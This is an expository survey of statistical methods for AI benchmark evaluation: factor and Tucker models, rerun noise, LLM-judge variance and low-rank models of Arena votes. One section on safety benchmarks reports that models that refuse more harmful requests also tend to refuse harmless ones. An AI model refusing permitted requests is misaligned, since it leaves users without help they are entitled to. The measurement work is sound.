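Prediction is weak evidence for a general factor. Independent factors predict held-out answers about as well as the bifactor structure does, although they leave out everything the benchmarks have in common. A model's other answers on the same benchmark are apparently enough to predict a held-out one. The main evidence for a general factor is that structures without any link between benchmarks can't reproduce the correlations.

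The low accuracy of the two correlated versions is also questionable. These versions include independent factors as a special case and add only 15 correlations. With thousands of models, overfitting 15 numbers is unlikely to reduce accuracy from 0.95 to 0.73. A numerical problem in estimating the models' abilities seems more likely. If so, the low accuracy is a poor reason to reject correlated abilities.

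For the control in the last column, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the items' benchmark labels and refitted the structures. Compared with a single general factor, the bifactor structure raises the CFI by 0.083 with the real labels and by 0.037 with random ones. So almost half of the gain comes from having more factors, regardless of which items they group together. A Tucker fit should be checked the same way, because adding components always improves a least-squares fit.

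Some of the six benchmark abilities are also measured more reliably than others. In the small samples of items, the general factor has a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The specific factors for instruction following (IF-Eval) and mathematics (MATH Level 5) reach 0.68 and 0.62, but those for the other four benchmarks lie between 0.25 and 0.29. Longer tests would raise these values, but a benchmark with a narrow purpose seems to give a clearer factor than a broad collection such as BIG-Bench Hard.

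### Correlations that remain between items

Factor models for items assume local independence, which means that among models with the same abilities, getting one item right doesn't make getting another right any more or less likely. Suppose models of equal ability have a 50% chance of getting each of two items right. Under local independence, they should get both right 25% of the time. If the items are near-copies of each other, the models will get both right almost 50% of the time, and this excess is called local dependence.

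Hardy and colleagues tested for this by estimating how strongly the errors for pairs of items would correlate if the model allowed it. Averaged over many samples, these correlations remained under all six structures. Items from different benchmarks were generally more closely related than any structure predicted. The main exception was IF-Eval and MuSR, whose items were less closely related than the structures predicted.

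One cause is duplication. In a standardised table of 100 otherwise unrelated items, ten copies of one question form a component with 10% of the variance. A Tucker or principal component fit would keep this component, although it represents only one question. Averaging the items would give that question ten times the weight of any other.

The other cause is a trait that the structure leaves out, such as how well an AI model keeps to the required answer format. In a factor model with a fixed structure, such a trait shows up as misfit, so the analyst at least has a warning. In a least-squares fit with a spare component, that component absorbs the trait without any warning, as with the faulty harness in the earlier example. The bifactor model can have a similar problem, since in data on people it tends to overstate the general factor and absorb local dependence.

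Hardy and colleagues related the latent abilities to model size and tuning. Using a chat template, which formats the prompt as a conversation, was associated with a rise of 1.82 on the IF-Eval factor and a fall of 1.03 on the MuSR factor. Averaging the two benchmarks would hide most of these opposite effects. Hardy and colleagues suggest a trade-off between following instructions and reasoning flexibly. The format of the tests may also play a role, because IF-Eval asks for written answers and MuSR is multiple choice. The MuSR effect is much less stable across samples of items, with a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the IF-Eval effect.

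### Fine-tuned copies and contributors

Many leaderboard entries are derived from a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, because treating the entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. For example, twenty versions whose abilities correlate at 0.5 provide roughly as much information about average ability as two unrelated models.

Their comparison of the six structures does not correct for this, but the later analyses do, in different ways. The regression on latent abilities gives each group of submissions from the same contributor a shared deviation. This accounts for one person uploading ten versions of a model, but not for ten people fine-tuning the same base model. A separate analysis of variance also includes the base architecture.

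That analysis uses benchmark scores, not scores on individual items. Benchmark difficulty accounts for 43% of the variance in scores, the contributor for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2% and the type of tuning or deployment for 1.9%. Interactions and unexplained variation make up the rest. Centring would remove the variance due to difficulty, and the contributor's share of the remaining variance would be about 15%. "Contributor" means a Hugging Face account combined with whether the model or its base model is still available, so it covers training data, computing budgets and documentation habits as well as skill.

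Contributors account for only 3.0% of the variance in the latent abilities after adjusting for size and tuning. The 3.0% and 8.6% figures have different denominators and controls, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of the 8.6% was spurious. Contributors can't be a mode in a Tucker model because each submission has only one contributor. Their influence would appear in the model components, where a contributor's house style could be mistaken for a capability.

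### Three factors from 858 questions

Huang and Gu analysed a complete table of 5,055 models and 858 items from Metabench, a selection of informative questions from an older version of the leaderboard. Their method did not use information about which benchmark each item came from. The log-odds of a correct answer equal an intercept for the item plus three products, each of a model's weight and the item's weight. This is a rank-3 model with a logistic curve in place of least squares. The intercepts closely follow the items' average accuracy, so the factors don't have to account for difficulty.

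After a varimax rotation, which looks for simple structure, the factors line up with the source benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, has the largest weights on the first, which Huang and Gu name quantitative reasoning.
- HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense, dominate the second, named procedural commonsense.
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, has the largest weights on the third, named misconception resistance.

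The other two benchmarks, ARC (school science) and MMLU, don't define a factor. Huang and Gu chose three factors because the result was stable across random splits of the data and easy to interpret. A fourth or fifth factor might have separated HellaSwag from WinoGrande. No general factor appeared, but that isn't evidence that none exists, because varimax rotation tends to spread general ability over several factors.

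The quantitative factor has a further ambiguity. GSM8K, which supplies 28% of the items, is the only mathematics test among the six and the only one that requires models to write out an answer instead of choosing one. A least-squares fit to the flattened table would probably find a similar component, and neither method could separate mathematical skill from the ability to produce an answer in the expected form.

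Huang and Gu also calculated how uncertain the rankings are. For each factor, they constructed intervals designed to contain the true ranks of all 5,055 models at once with 95% confidence. Every interval they display for the five leading models on each factor includes first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of places. The method was conservative in simulations, where its 95% intervals contained all the true ranks every time. But it assumes local independence, and related items carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the intervals could be too narrow if items are related. An ordinary Tucker fit would give each of these models a single position without an interval.

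Hardy and colleagues found a similar weakness at the top of the newer leaderboard. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of by the leaderboard's average, only one model from the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% remained in the top tenth.

### A safety benchmark that loads in reverse

Safety tests differ from ability tests in that a higher score on one safety test can go with a lower score on another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis of these abilities for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explains 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. These percentages leave out most of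 the variation between individual answers.

The first factor is refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and its correlations with the other two range from −0.67 to −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

Averaging scores on these tests hides the trade-off. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, while a model that refuses nothing would score 0% and 100%. Both would average 50%, the same as a model that scores 50% on each. A Tucker fit would keep the contrast because least squares allows weights of opposite sign, but a version restricted to positive weights would need more than one component to represent it.

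Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the combined score easier to measure. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the correlation with the full ranking on the three benchmarks rises from 0.79 to 0.96. However, the reversed score rises when a model refuses harmless requests, so it measures strictness well but is a bad measure of how safely and usefully the model behaves. Measuring safe and useful behavior requires two numbers.

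The other two factors have weaker support. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, although Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The contextual harm factor combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, but AdvBench also consists of harmful requests, so the name fits only Health-ORSC. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching to grade answers, so this factor may partly reflect whether a model words its refusals in a way that a string match can recognise.

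Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to 5,055 items. Prediction for held-out models improved most with the second dimension, less than half as much with the third, and even less with the fourth. A criterion that penalises complexity selected the two-dimensional model. The researchers conclude that at least two dimensions are robust and that the third adds only modest structure.

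### Skills or benchmarks

The studies differ on whether factors follow skills or benchmarks, partly because their methods allow different groupings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduce each benchmark to one ability before the main factor analysis, so their factors can group benchmarks but never divide one. The bifactor structure gives each benchmark its own factor and cannot represent a skill that two of them share. Huang and Gu's method could have found groups of items that cut across benchmarks, but the groups it found mostly matched the benchmarks. Luo and colleagues looked within tasks and found groups based on the answer key rather than on a skill or benchmark.

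Huang and Gu's factors closely match the benchmarks their items came from, but in a control by Hardy and colleagues, shuffled labels gave almost half of the bifactor structure's gain in fit over a single general factor. This is the clearest conflict among the findings, and the choice of benchmarks could explain much of it. GSM8K and TruthfulQA each test one kind of question in one format, whereas MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard cover many subjects or tasks. A benchmark label is therefore more informative about an item from GSM8K or TruthfulQA.

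Even if a factor matches a benchmark perfectly, the match doesn't show which of the benchmark's features matters. Adding multiple-choice mathematics questions to Huang and Gu's data would help separate subject from format. If the new questions loaded with GSM8K on the first factor, the name "quantitative reasoning" would be more convincing. If they grouped with the other multiple-choice tests, the factor would mainly reflect the format. Unequal practice could complicate the result, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' two mathematics tests.

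## What repeated runs, prompts and judges reveal about noise

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, includes two runs of the same model on the same 980 coding tasks. On 113 tasks (11.5%), the result changed between pass and fail. The results should have been identical because the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was zero both times. A Tucker model fitted to one run would treat all of that run's outcomes as facts about the model and the tasks. Repeated runs show how much of a score is chance, and varying the prompts, harnesses or judges shows how much depends on the evaluator's choices.

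### Splitting a score into its sources

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variance of scores among the conditions of measurement. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to benchmarks that use AI models as judges. The design is crossed: every judge grades every system on every item, several times over. The score of system s on item i from judge j in run r is

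x_sijr = μ + v_s + v_i + v_j + v_si + v_sj + v_ij + v_sij + e_sijr.

Here μ is the overall average. The main effects v_s, v_i and v_j measure how good the system is, how easy the item is and how lenient the judge is. The interaction v_sj measures how much judge j favours system s beyond what the main effects predict, and v_si and v_ij work the same way for their pairs. The three-way interaction v_sij is specific to one combination of system, item and judge, and e_sijr varies from run to run. Each term has its own variance component, written σ²_s, σ²_sj and so on.

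If all systems face the same items and judges, the terms without an s are the same for every system and can't change a ranking. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error variance that matters for ranking is

σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r).

A judge who takes a point off every answer doesn't change the ranking, but could make every system fail a safety test with a fixed pass mark. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) therefore distinguishes relative error, which reorders scores, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all scores equally. Centring a score tensor over the AI models removes exactly the terms that cannot reorder them, so the centred data used for the Tucker fit contain only the terms with an s, plus the noise.

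The analyst must also decide whether to treat the judges as a fixed panel or as a sample of the judges someone might reasonably use. This choice affects reliability, the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects real differences. In Kishore's simulated data, averaging over four prompts and three judge models gives a reliability of 0.98 if the conclusions concern only those three judges, and 0.93 if they extend to all comparable models.

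### What a single run can't separate

With one run per cell, the interaction v_sij can't be separated from the noise e_sijr because the score contains only their sum. An interaction of 0.3 with noise of −0.1 gives the same score as no interaction with noise of 0.2. Repeated runs separate the two variances because the spread within a cell estimates σ²_e alone. The mean square for the three-way interaction (its sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom) has an expected value of σ²_e + n_r σ²_sij, so subtracting the estimate of σ²_e and dividing by n_r gives an estimate of σ²_sij.

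The problem is worse in an ordinary leaderboard table, where the highest-order interaction is between models and benchmarks. Any component that contrasts coding with knowledge describes that interaction, and with one score per cell it is mixed with rerun noise. The number of items gives the binomial error, but that leaves out variation from prompts and harnesses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly notes that one judge with one prompt provides no variance between judges, so the judge's errors merge with the other components and no later calculation can separate them.

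One way around the lack of repeats is to assume that the interaction has a particular form. The statistician John Tukey's test does this. *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test* (Šimeček and Šimečková, 2012) reports that the test works fairly well when the interaction is a product of the main effects but has very low power for more general interactions. A Tucker model makes a looser assumption, that the real interaction is concentrated in a few components. But even in pure noise, the largest component explains on average about 75% of the interaction in a table of four systems and four judges, and about 6% in a table of 100 by 50.

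### Reruns in ReasonBENCH

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) used six tasks to test ten reasoning strategies on one model and twelve models with one simple prompting method. They aimed for 30 runs of each combination. They then attributed the variance in item scores to its sources in a fixed order, starting with benchmarks, systems and items.

| Source of variance | Strategies | Models |
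|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, systems, items and their interactions | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Repeat effects | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Number of tokens used | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |

The repeat effect, about 1% of the variance, covers only runs that go better or worse across a whole benchmark, so it misses some of the variation between reruns. If a system gets question 5 right and question 9 wrong in one run, and the reverse in the next, its average doesn't change and both flips count as unexplained variance.

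The decomposition accounts for each system's results on each item before it gets to the repeat effect. If that system-by-item term covers every combination, all the variance left after it comes from differences between runs. This remainder is 31.7% of the variance for strategies and 28.1% for models, so rerun noise would then be closer to 30% of the variance in single item scores than to 1%. Some of this noise may come from the grader, since one of the six tasks uses an AI judge.

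A better evaluator reduced the spread between runs, at least for strategies that score partial solutions as they search, but lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce it.

### Judges that more items can't average out

Anand's data come from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), nine judges and three runs, on a scale from 0 to 5. In the formula for the error variance, the system-by-judge term σ²_sj/n_j doesn't contain the number of items. With a single judge, adding items therefore can't raise the reliability above

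σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj).

This ceiling is 0.60 for MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. With one judge and one run, two systems must differ by at least 0.63 points on 30 items, or 0.54 on 80, for the difference to be statistically significant. Anand's variance components imply that this threshold would still be about 0.47 with infinitely many items. Anand also collected 17 MT-Bench improvements from published papers, all below 0.54 points.

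The ceiling depends on which judges are used and what they are asked to do. The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and with only the six current judges the ceiling rises to 0.80. When judges choose the better of two answers instead of giving points, the ceiling is 0.99, but a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first.

If some judges consistently favor certain systems, a Tucker component capturing that preference would recur in every run and become clearer with more items. It would pass most stability tests, even though it would reflect the judges' preferences as much as the systems' abilities.

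All three runs in this study grade the same answers. If a system happened to write a bad answer to one question, every judge graded that answer in every run, and the bad luck appears in the analysis as system-by-item interaction. To measure that kind of noise, an evaluator has to generate new answers.

### Prompts, temperature and scoring

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a similar model with terms for items, prompt wordings, temperature, models or judges, and repeats. On answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge accounts for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7% and the prompt-by-judge interaction for 12.4%. Repeats account for less than 0.5%, and temperature for a negligible amount.

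These percentages aren't comparable with those in ReasonBENCH, which divides the variance of scores on single items. Messing divides the variance of an average over the whole benchmark, in which most of the rerun noise has already cancelled out, and notes that this noise is large for single items.

The 43.8% also overstates how much judges affect a ranking, because it consists of differences in overall strictness. A judge's preference for a particular system is harder to find in this analysis because Messing treats each system's answer to each prompt as a separate item, which makes the preference part of the item-by-judge interaction.

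On MMLU, which needs no judge, items account for about 80% of the variance of the average, and the three prompt terms together account for 2.7%. The second figure depends on which prompts count as equivalent. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

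The benefit of averaging also depends on the scoring format. For comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with the human votes by 5.5 percentage points when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and by 1.3 points when they picked a winner directly.

### The same variance in two patterns

A variance component gives the size of an interaction but not its pattern. In the invented table below, cases A and B are two different panels, each with four judges grading four systems. The main effects have been subtracted, so each number is how many points more or less a judge gives a system than the averages would predict.

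| System | A: judge 1 | A: judge 2 | A: judge 3 | A: judge 4 | B: judge 1 | B: judge 2 | B: judge 3 | B: judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The squares add up to 48 in both cases, and both interactions have nine degrees of freedom, (4 − 1) × (4 − 1), so their variance components are identical. The recommended number of judges under generalizability theory would therefore be the same for both.

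Decomposing the interaction into components distinguishes case A from case B. Case A has a single component, with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 on the systems and 3, −1, −1 and −1 on the judges. Judge 1 prefers systems 1 and 2, and the other three judges agree with one another, so dropping judge 1 removes the interaction completely. Case B has three components of equal size. Each judge favours one system, perhaps the one from its own developer, and dropping any one judge would leave the other three preferences in place. Ignoring each judge's score for its own developer's system would be a better remedy.

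Tucker decomposition is closely related to analysis of variance. If the hand-picked averages and differences from the earlier worked example are scaled to length 1, the squares of their core entries are the sums of squares that an analysis of variance would report. In a Tucker model fitted by least squares, the contrasts are instead estimated from the scores, so the model can show that judge 1 differs from the others even if nobody specified that comparison in advance.

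### A noise floor for components

Plant breeders use the two methods together when they grow several crop varieties at several sites. They subtract the variety and site averages, then run a principal component analysis on the interaction that remains. To decide how many components to keep, *Adaptation of faba bean cultivars across Norwegian environments* estimates the noise in the interaction's sum of squares as the interaction's degrees of freedom times the error mean square. The rest of the sum of squares is signal, and the paper keeps enough components to account for roughly that amount.

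Suppose the four judges grade the four systems twice, and the variance between runs within a cell is 4. The average of two runs has a noise variance of 2, so noise adds about 9 × 2 = 18 to the interaction's sum of squares. If the observed total is 48, the signal is about 30. If all the signal belongs to one real component, the three observed components have sums of squares of roughly 40, 7 and 1.

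The component of 40 is well above the noise floor, since pure noise would produce a largest component of about 13.5 on average. The other two are about the size we would expect from noise. But the real component also includes about 10 units of noise, so even a component worth keeping looks stronger than it is.

Rejecting this component because 40 is more than the estimated signal of 30 would be a mistake. Such a strict cut-off may explain some results in *Characterization of Groundnut (Arachis hypogaea L.) Test Locations Using Representative Testing Environments*, where between 28% and 55% of the interaction was noise. The signal rule kept no components for pod yield, although 45% of the interaction was signal, and at most one for each other trait. A conventional significance test kept one component for pod yield and two or three for each other trait.

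Removing noise can also change which entries come first. According to the FAO, the United Nations food agency, fewer crop varieties win at least one site after noise is removed, because weaker varieties had occasionally won by luck. The same should hold for models that lead on a single benchmark.

For a score tensor, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Run every cell at least three times, generating new answers each time, and set one run aside.
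2. Average the other runs, centre over models and fit the Tucker model.
3. As in parallel analysis, fit the same model to simulated noise, here based on the spread between runs in each cell. Keep a component only if it is larger than the largest noise component in 95% of the simulations.
4. Centre the held-out run and multiply it by the transposed factor matrices to get a new core. Entries that reflect real structure should keep their sign and most of their size, while entries that reflect noise should be scattered around zero.

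In the example with four judges, a noise component's held-out core entry would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The real component's entry would average a little under 5.5, the square root of 30.

The spread needs a separate estimate for each cell because noise is often concentrated in a few items. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. Yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others, while 15 always passed and one always failed. A single average variance would set the noise floor too low for a component that depends on the unstable items.

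With few runs, an evaluator can pool these estimates over similar items. Comparing only the runs' total scores wastes most of the information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulates five runs of 100 questions and finds that the noise estimate from the five totals has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

Repeats also measure noise only if each one is actually run again. In Anand's study, the software that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated gradings, which made the rerun noise look like zero. A held-out run doesn't protect against a faulty harness, because the harness makes the same mistakes every time.

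These repeats are expensive and a poor way to improve a ranking. For judged benchmarks, Anand finds that a single run with more judges and items is the best use of every budget he considers. It therefore makes sense to estimate the noise in a small pilot study, as Messing recommends, and spend the rest of the budget elsewhere.

### When a little noise matters

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 percentage points. If the true scores of models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15 points, this rerun noise makes up 1% of the variance, too little to notice in a factor analysis.

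When two models' true scores differ by one point, the difference between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the worse model comes out ahead in about a third of single-run comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes 36 runs of each agent to reliably detect a one-point difference, and nine to detect a two-point difference.

Like item-sampling error, rerun noise is larger on shorter tests. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to 7.5 points on 20 similar tasks. The projects in *WatchPoint* have about 20 tasks each. Between identical runs, one project's score fell from 30% to 0% and another's from 60% to 25%. A tensor with a separate entry for each small project would contain a lot of this noise, even if the overall averages were stable.

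Comparing two models on the same questions removes the differences in difficulty that both models share. Wang found that for many pairs of models, on tests with right or wrong answers, the remaining variation is mostly rerun noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two models typically need to differ by 8 points to be statistically distinguishable with one answer per question. Averaging many answers to each question reduces this to 2–4 points.

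Averaging reruns helps less when most of the uncertainty comes from other sources. Neighbouring systems among the ten best in Anand's study differ by only about 0.01 points on the five-point scale. A single judge puts them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and using three judges barely improves this. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents that work in a command line, and its leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for models doing better in some harnesses than others, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

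## What happened when tensor models were fitted to evaluation data

Few researchers have fitted tensor models directly to evaluation results, and those who have mostly wanted to predict scores they had not collected. An early example comes from 2021, when most language systems still did only one task each.

### Filling in a tensor of test results

In *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how a language system would score on a test without running it. One of their four tasks was named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The scores for this task form a tensor with four modes: models, datasets, attributes and buckets. An attribute is a measurable property of the test examples, such as the length of a name, and the buckets divide the examples into four ranges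 of that property. One cell might hold a model's score on the longest names in a collection of news reports.

This tensor has 11 models, 6 datasets, 9 attributes and 4 buckets, which makes 2,376 cells, all filled. A second four-way tensor covers Chinese word segmentation, the task of finding the boundaries between words. Two three-way tensors cover machine translation, with 35% of cells missing, and part-of-speech tagging, with 2% missing.

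Ye and colleagues tested two low-rank methods. The first, a CP decomposition with five components, describes the entity recognition tensor with 150 numbers. The second, robust principal component analysis, splits the data into a low-rank part and a sparse part that contains a few large deviations. They compared these with XGBoost and LightGBM, which combine many decision trees, and with predicting the average of the known scores. In each of five rounds they hid a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. The table gives the root mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row because the tasks use different scales.

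| Task | Average of known scores | XGBoost | LightGBM | CP | Robust PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| Word segmentation | 0.137 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Translation | 6.388 | 2.463 | 2.389 | 4.065 | 2.920 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 29.09 | 7.319 | 7.673 | 24.70 | 5.860 |

CP beats the average on every task but does worse than every other method. On tagging it hardly improves on the average, while robust PCA has the lowest error of any method. Ye and colleagues suggest that CP works poorly on data that vary a lot along some dimensions. Robust PCA's success on the same tensor suggests that the low-rank structure is there, and that a few extreme scores may have pulled the CP fit away from it.

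The four-way tensors are also less crossed than they look, because a bucket's position in the array has no fixed meaning. Bucket 4 contains the longest names under one attribute and the most consistently labelled names under another. Item numbers have the same problem, but it is milder here because the buckets at least run from low to high. Each name in a dataset also falls into one bucket of every attribute, so when the researchers hid a cell, the names in it still contributed to the same model's scores under the other eight attributes. This makes the hidden score easier to predict than a new model's score would be.

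The uncertainty estimates were poor. Ye and colleagues refitted each method to many resampled versions of the data and used the spread of the predictions as an interval. On entity recognition, even the full range from the lowest to the highest prediction contained the true score only 75% of the time for XGBoost, 68% for CP and 31% for robust PCA. The spread reflects how much a prediction depends on the training data but not the noise in the new score itself, so these intervals are bound to be too narrow.

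### Scores seen only through votes

On Arena, the public voting site also known as Chatbot Arena or LMArena, nobody observes a score, only which of two anonymous models' answers a user preferred. The standard way of turning such votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which dates from the 1950s. If model a has score t_au in task category u, then

probability that a beats b in category u = σ(t_au − t_bu),

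where σ is the logistic curve. Suppose three models have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in coding. The first beats the second 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time.

Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Votes therefore determine the scores in each category only up to an added constant, and can't be used to tell whether a category is hard for all the models. Li and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the scores in each category to sum to zero, so the three models get 1, 0 and −1. This is the same as centring over models, which is optional with an ordinary score table but unavoidable with votes.

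Li and colleagues assume that the unseen scores form a tensor with Tucker structure. The first mode is models, and the others can be task categories, languages, user groups or anything else that describes the setting of a vote. Li and colleagues aim to estimate, with confidence intervals, particular quantities such as the gap between two models in mathematics or the chance that one beats the other.

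The main difficulty is that votes differ in how much they reveal. A vote carries information p(1 − p) about the difference in scores, where p is the probability of a win. For an even match this is 0.25. If one model leads by 3 points and wins 95% of the time, it is 0.045, so a vote is worth less than a fifth as much. Popular models also appear in far more matches than others. The estimator deals with both problems as follows:

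1. Divide the votes at random into several groups and set one aside. Fit low-rank scores to the other votes by maximizing the Bradley-Terry-Luce likelihood.
2. Calculate how much a vote on each pair of models in each category should count towards the quantity of interest. This weight depends on how often such votes occur, how informative they are, and which changes in the scores the low-rank structure allows.
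3. For each vote in the group set aside, subtract the predicted probability from the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and multiply the difference by the weight. Add the average of these products to the estimate from step 1.
4. Repeat with each group set aside in turn and average the results.

Step 3 corrects the bias of the low-rank fit. If the fit gives one model a 60% chance of beating another, but that model wins 65% of the held-out votes between them, the correction widens the estimated gap. Li and colleagues prove that, as the number of votes grows, the variance of the corrected estimate approaches the lowest possible for an unbiased estimator.

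Step 2 inverts a large system of equations, and the inversion can become unstable when the information varies a lot between matches. Li and colleagues therefore also offer a "whitened" estimator, which divides each difference in step 3 by p(1 − p) to put all matches on the same scale. It needs no inversion, and its guarantees hold with fewer votes. However, its variance is larger, because dividing by a small number magnifies the effect of unexpected results. An upset counts as 0.5/0.25 = 2 in an even match, but as 0.95/0.0475 = 20 in a match with a 95% favourite.

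In simulations with 200 models, 200 categories and five true components, separate fits for each category had an average error of 2.69 per score, compared with 0.28 for a low-rank fit. Each category had only about 300 votes, so the average model appeared in three of them. The simulated data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, which real votes may not have.

### The Arena test

To test on real votes, Li and colleagues used the 30 most frequent models in a public Arena dataset. They sorted the prompts into ten non-overlapping categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, which left 81,150 votes. The largest category has 7.1 times as many votes as the smallest. As a reference, they fitted a separate Bradley-Terry-Luce model to all the votes in each category. Three components account for about 95% of the sum of squares of the resulting scores, so they used rank 3.

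Three components would account for only about half of the sum of squares in a table of pure noise this size, so the low rank is real. But the 95% doesn't show how much the second and third components contribute. Most of it could reflect differences in general strength, as with benchmark scores.

They then drew many smaller samples of votes and compared the low-rank estimator with separate fits to the same samples. The spread in the table is the average standard deviation of the estimates, and coverage is how often the low-rank estimator's 95% intervals contained the reference value.

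| Share of votes | Votes | Spread, separate fits | Spread, low-rank | Ratio | Coverage, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,230 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 1.24 | 95.4% |
| 10% | 8,115 | 0.298 | 0.203 | 1.47 | 95.2% |
| 5% | 4,058 | 0.379 | 0.252 | 1.50 | 93.2% |
| 2% | 1,623 | 2.245 | 0.408 | 5.50 | 91.5% |

At 20% of the data, the gain is modest but useful, since reducing the spread by a factor of 1.24 would normally take about 54% more votes. The factor of 5.5 at 2% is less impressive than it looks, because the smallest category then has around 54 votes for 30 models, and the average model appears in fewer than four of them. A model that wins all its matches has no finite Bradley-Terry-Luce score, and separate fits break down when this happens often.

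A fairer baseline would give each model one overall score and let its category scores differ from that only when the votes justify it. Like the tensor model, it would use votes from every category, but its only factor would be general strength, so comparing the two would show whether the second and third components contribute anything. Li and colleagues also chose rank 3 using all the votes, which someone with only 2% of them could not have done.

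The whitened estimator did badly. With 20% of the data, its estimates had 1.8 to 2.7 times the spread of those from separate fits on the four quantities tested. For example, its estimate of the chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 on a mathematics prompt had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for separate fits and 4.7 for the main low-rank estimator.

The Arena data in this test form a matrix of 30 models by 10 categories, and with only two modes, a Tucker model is an ordinary singular value decomposition. The mathematics covers tensors with any number of modes, but all the experiments, simulated and real, use two. Only theory supports the three-way case, and it assumes that the true scores have exactly the chosen ranks. Splitting the Arena votes by prompt language as well as category would add a third mode but leave far fewer votes per cell.

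### Automated raters as the third mode

Maia Polo and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on cheap ratings, do fit three modes: models, prompts and raters. One rater is the human public, whose labels are expensive. The others are automated raters, which are language models with different instructions. The score of model m on prompt p according to rater r follows a CP model,

ψ_mpr = Σ_l θ_ml · a_pl · γ_rl,

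and an ordinal likelihood turns it into the probability of each possible grade. When raters compare two answers instead of grading one, the probabilities depend on the difference between the two models' scores, as in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

The fit has two stages. The first estimates the weights of the models, prompts and automated raters using only the automated ratings, which are plentiful. The second holds those weights fixed and uses the human labels to estimate the human rater's row γ_0 and the cutoffs between grades. Because the products θ_ml · a_pl are already known for every model and prompt, the second stage is an ordinary regression with one coefficient per component. With ten components and a five-point scale, it estimates only ten coefficients and four cutoffs from the human labels.

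This is also why biased raters can be useful. If the automated raters reward long answers and people don't, the second stage can give the component for length a small or negative weight. In simulations, a varied panel of automated raters worked well even when all of them tended to disagree with people. Errors grew only when the raters were nearly identical and measured something different from what people cared about. At worst, the error was about twice that of a panel of unrelated raters.

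The researchers tested the method on three datasets:

- Gecko, a test of image generators, with about 1,000 prompts, four models, 8 automated raters and about 18,000 human comparisons.
- BigGen Bench, with 695 prompts, four answers to each, 15 automated raters and 2,780 human grades.
- A selection of nearly 5,000 Arena votes between ten language models, with 24 automated raters and one human vote per prompt.

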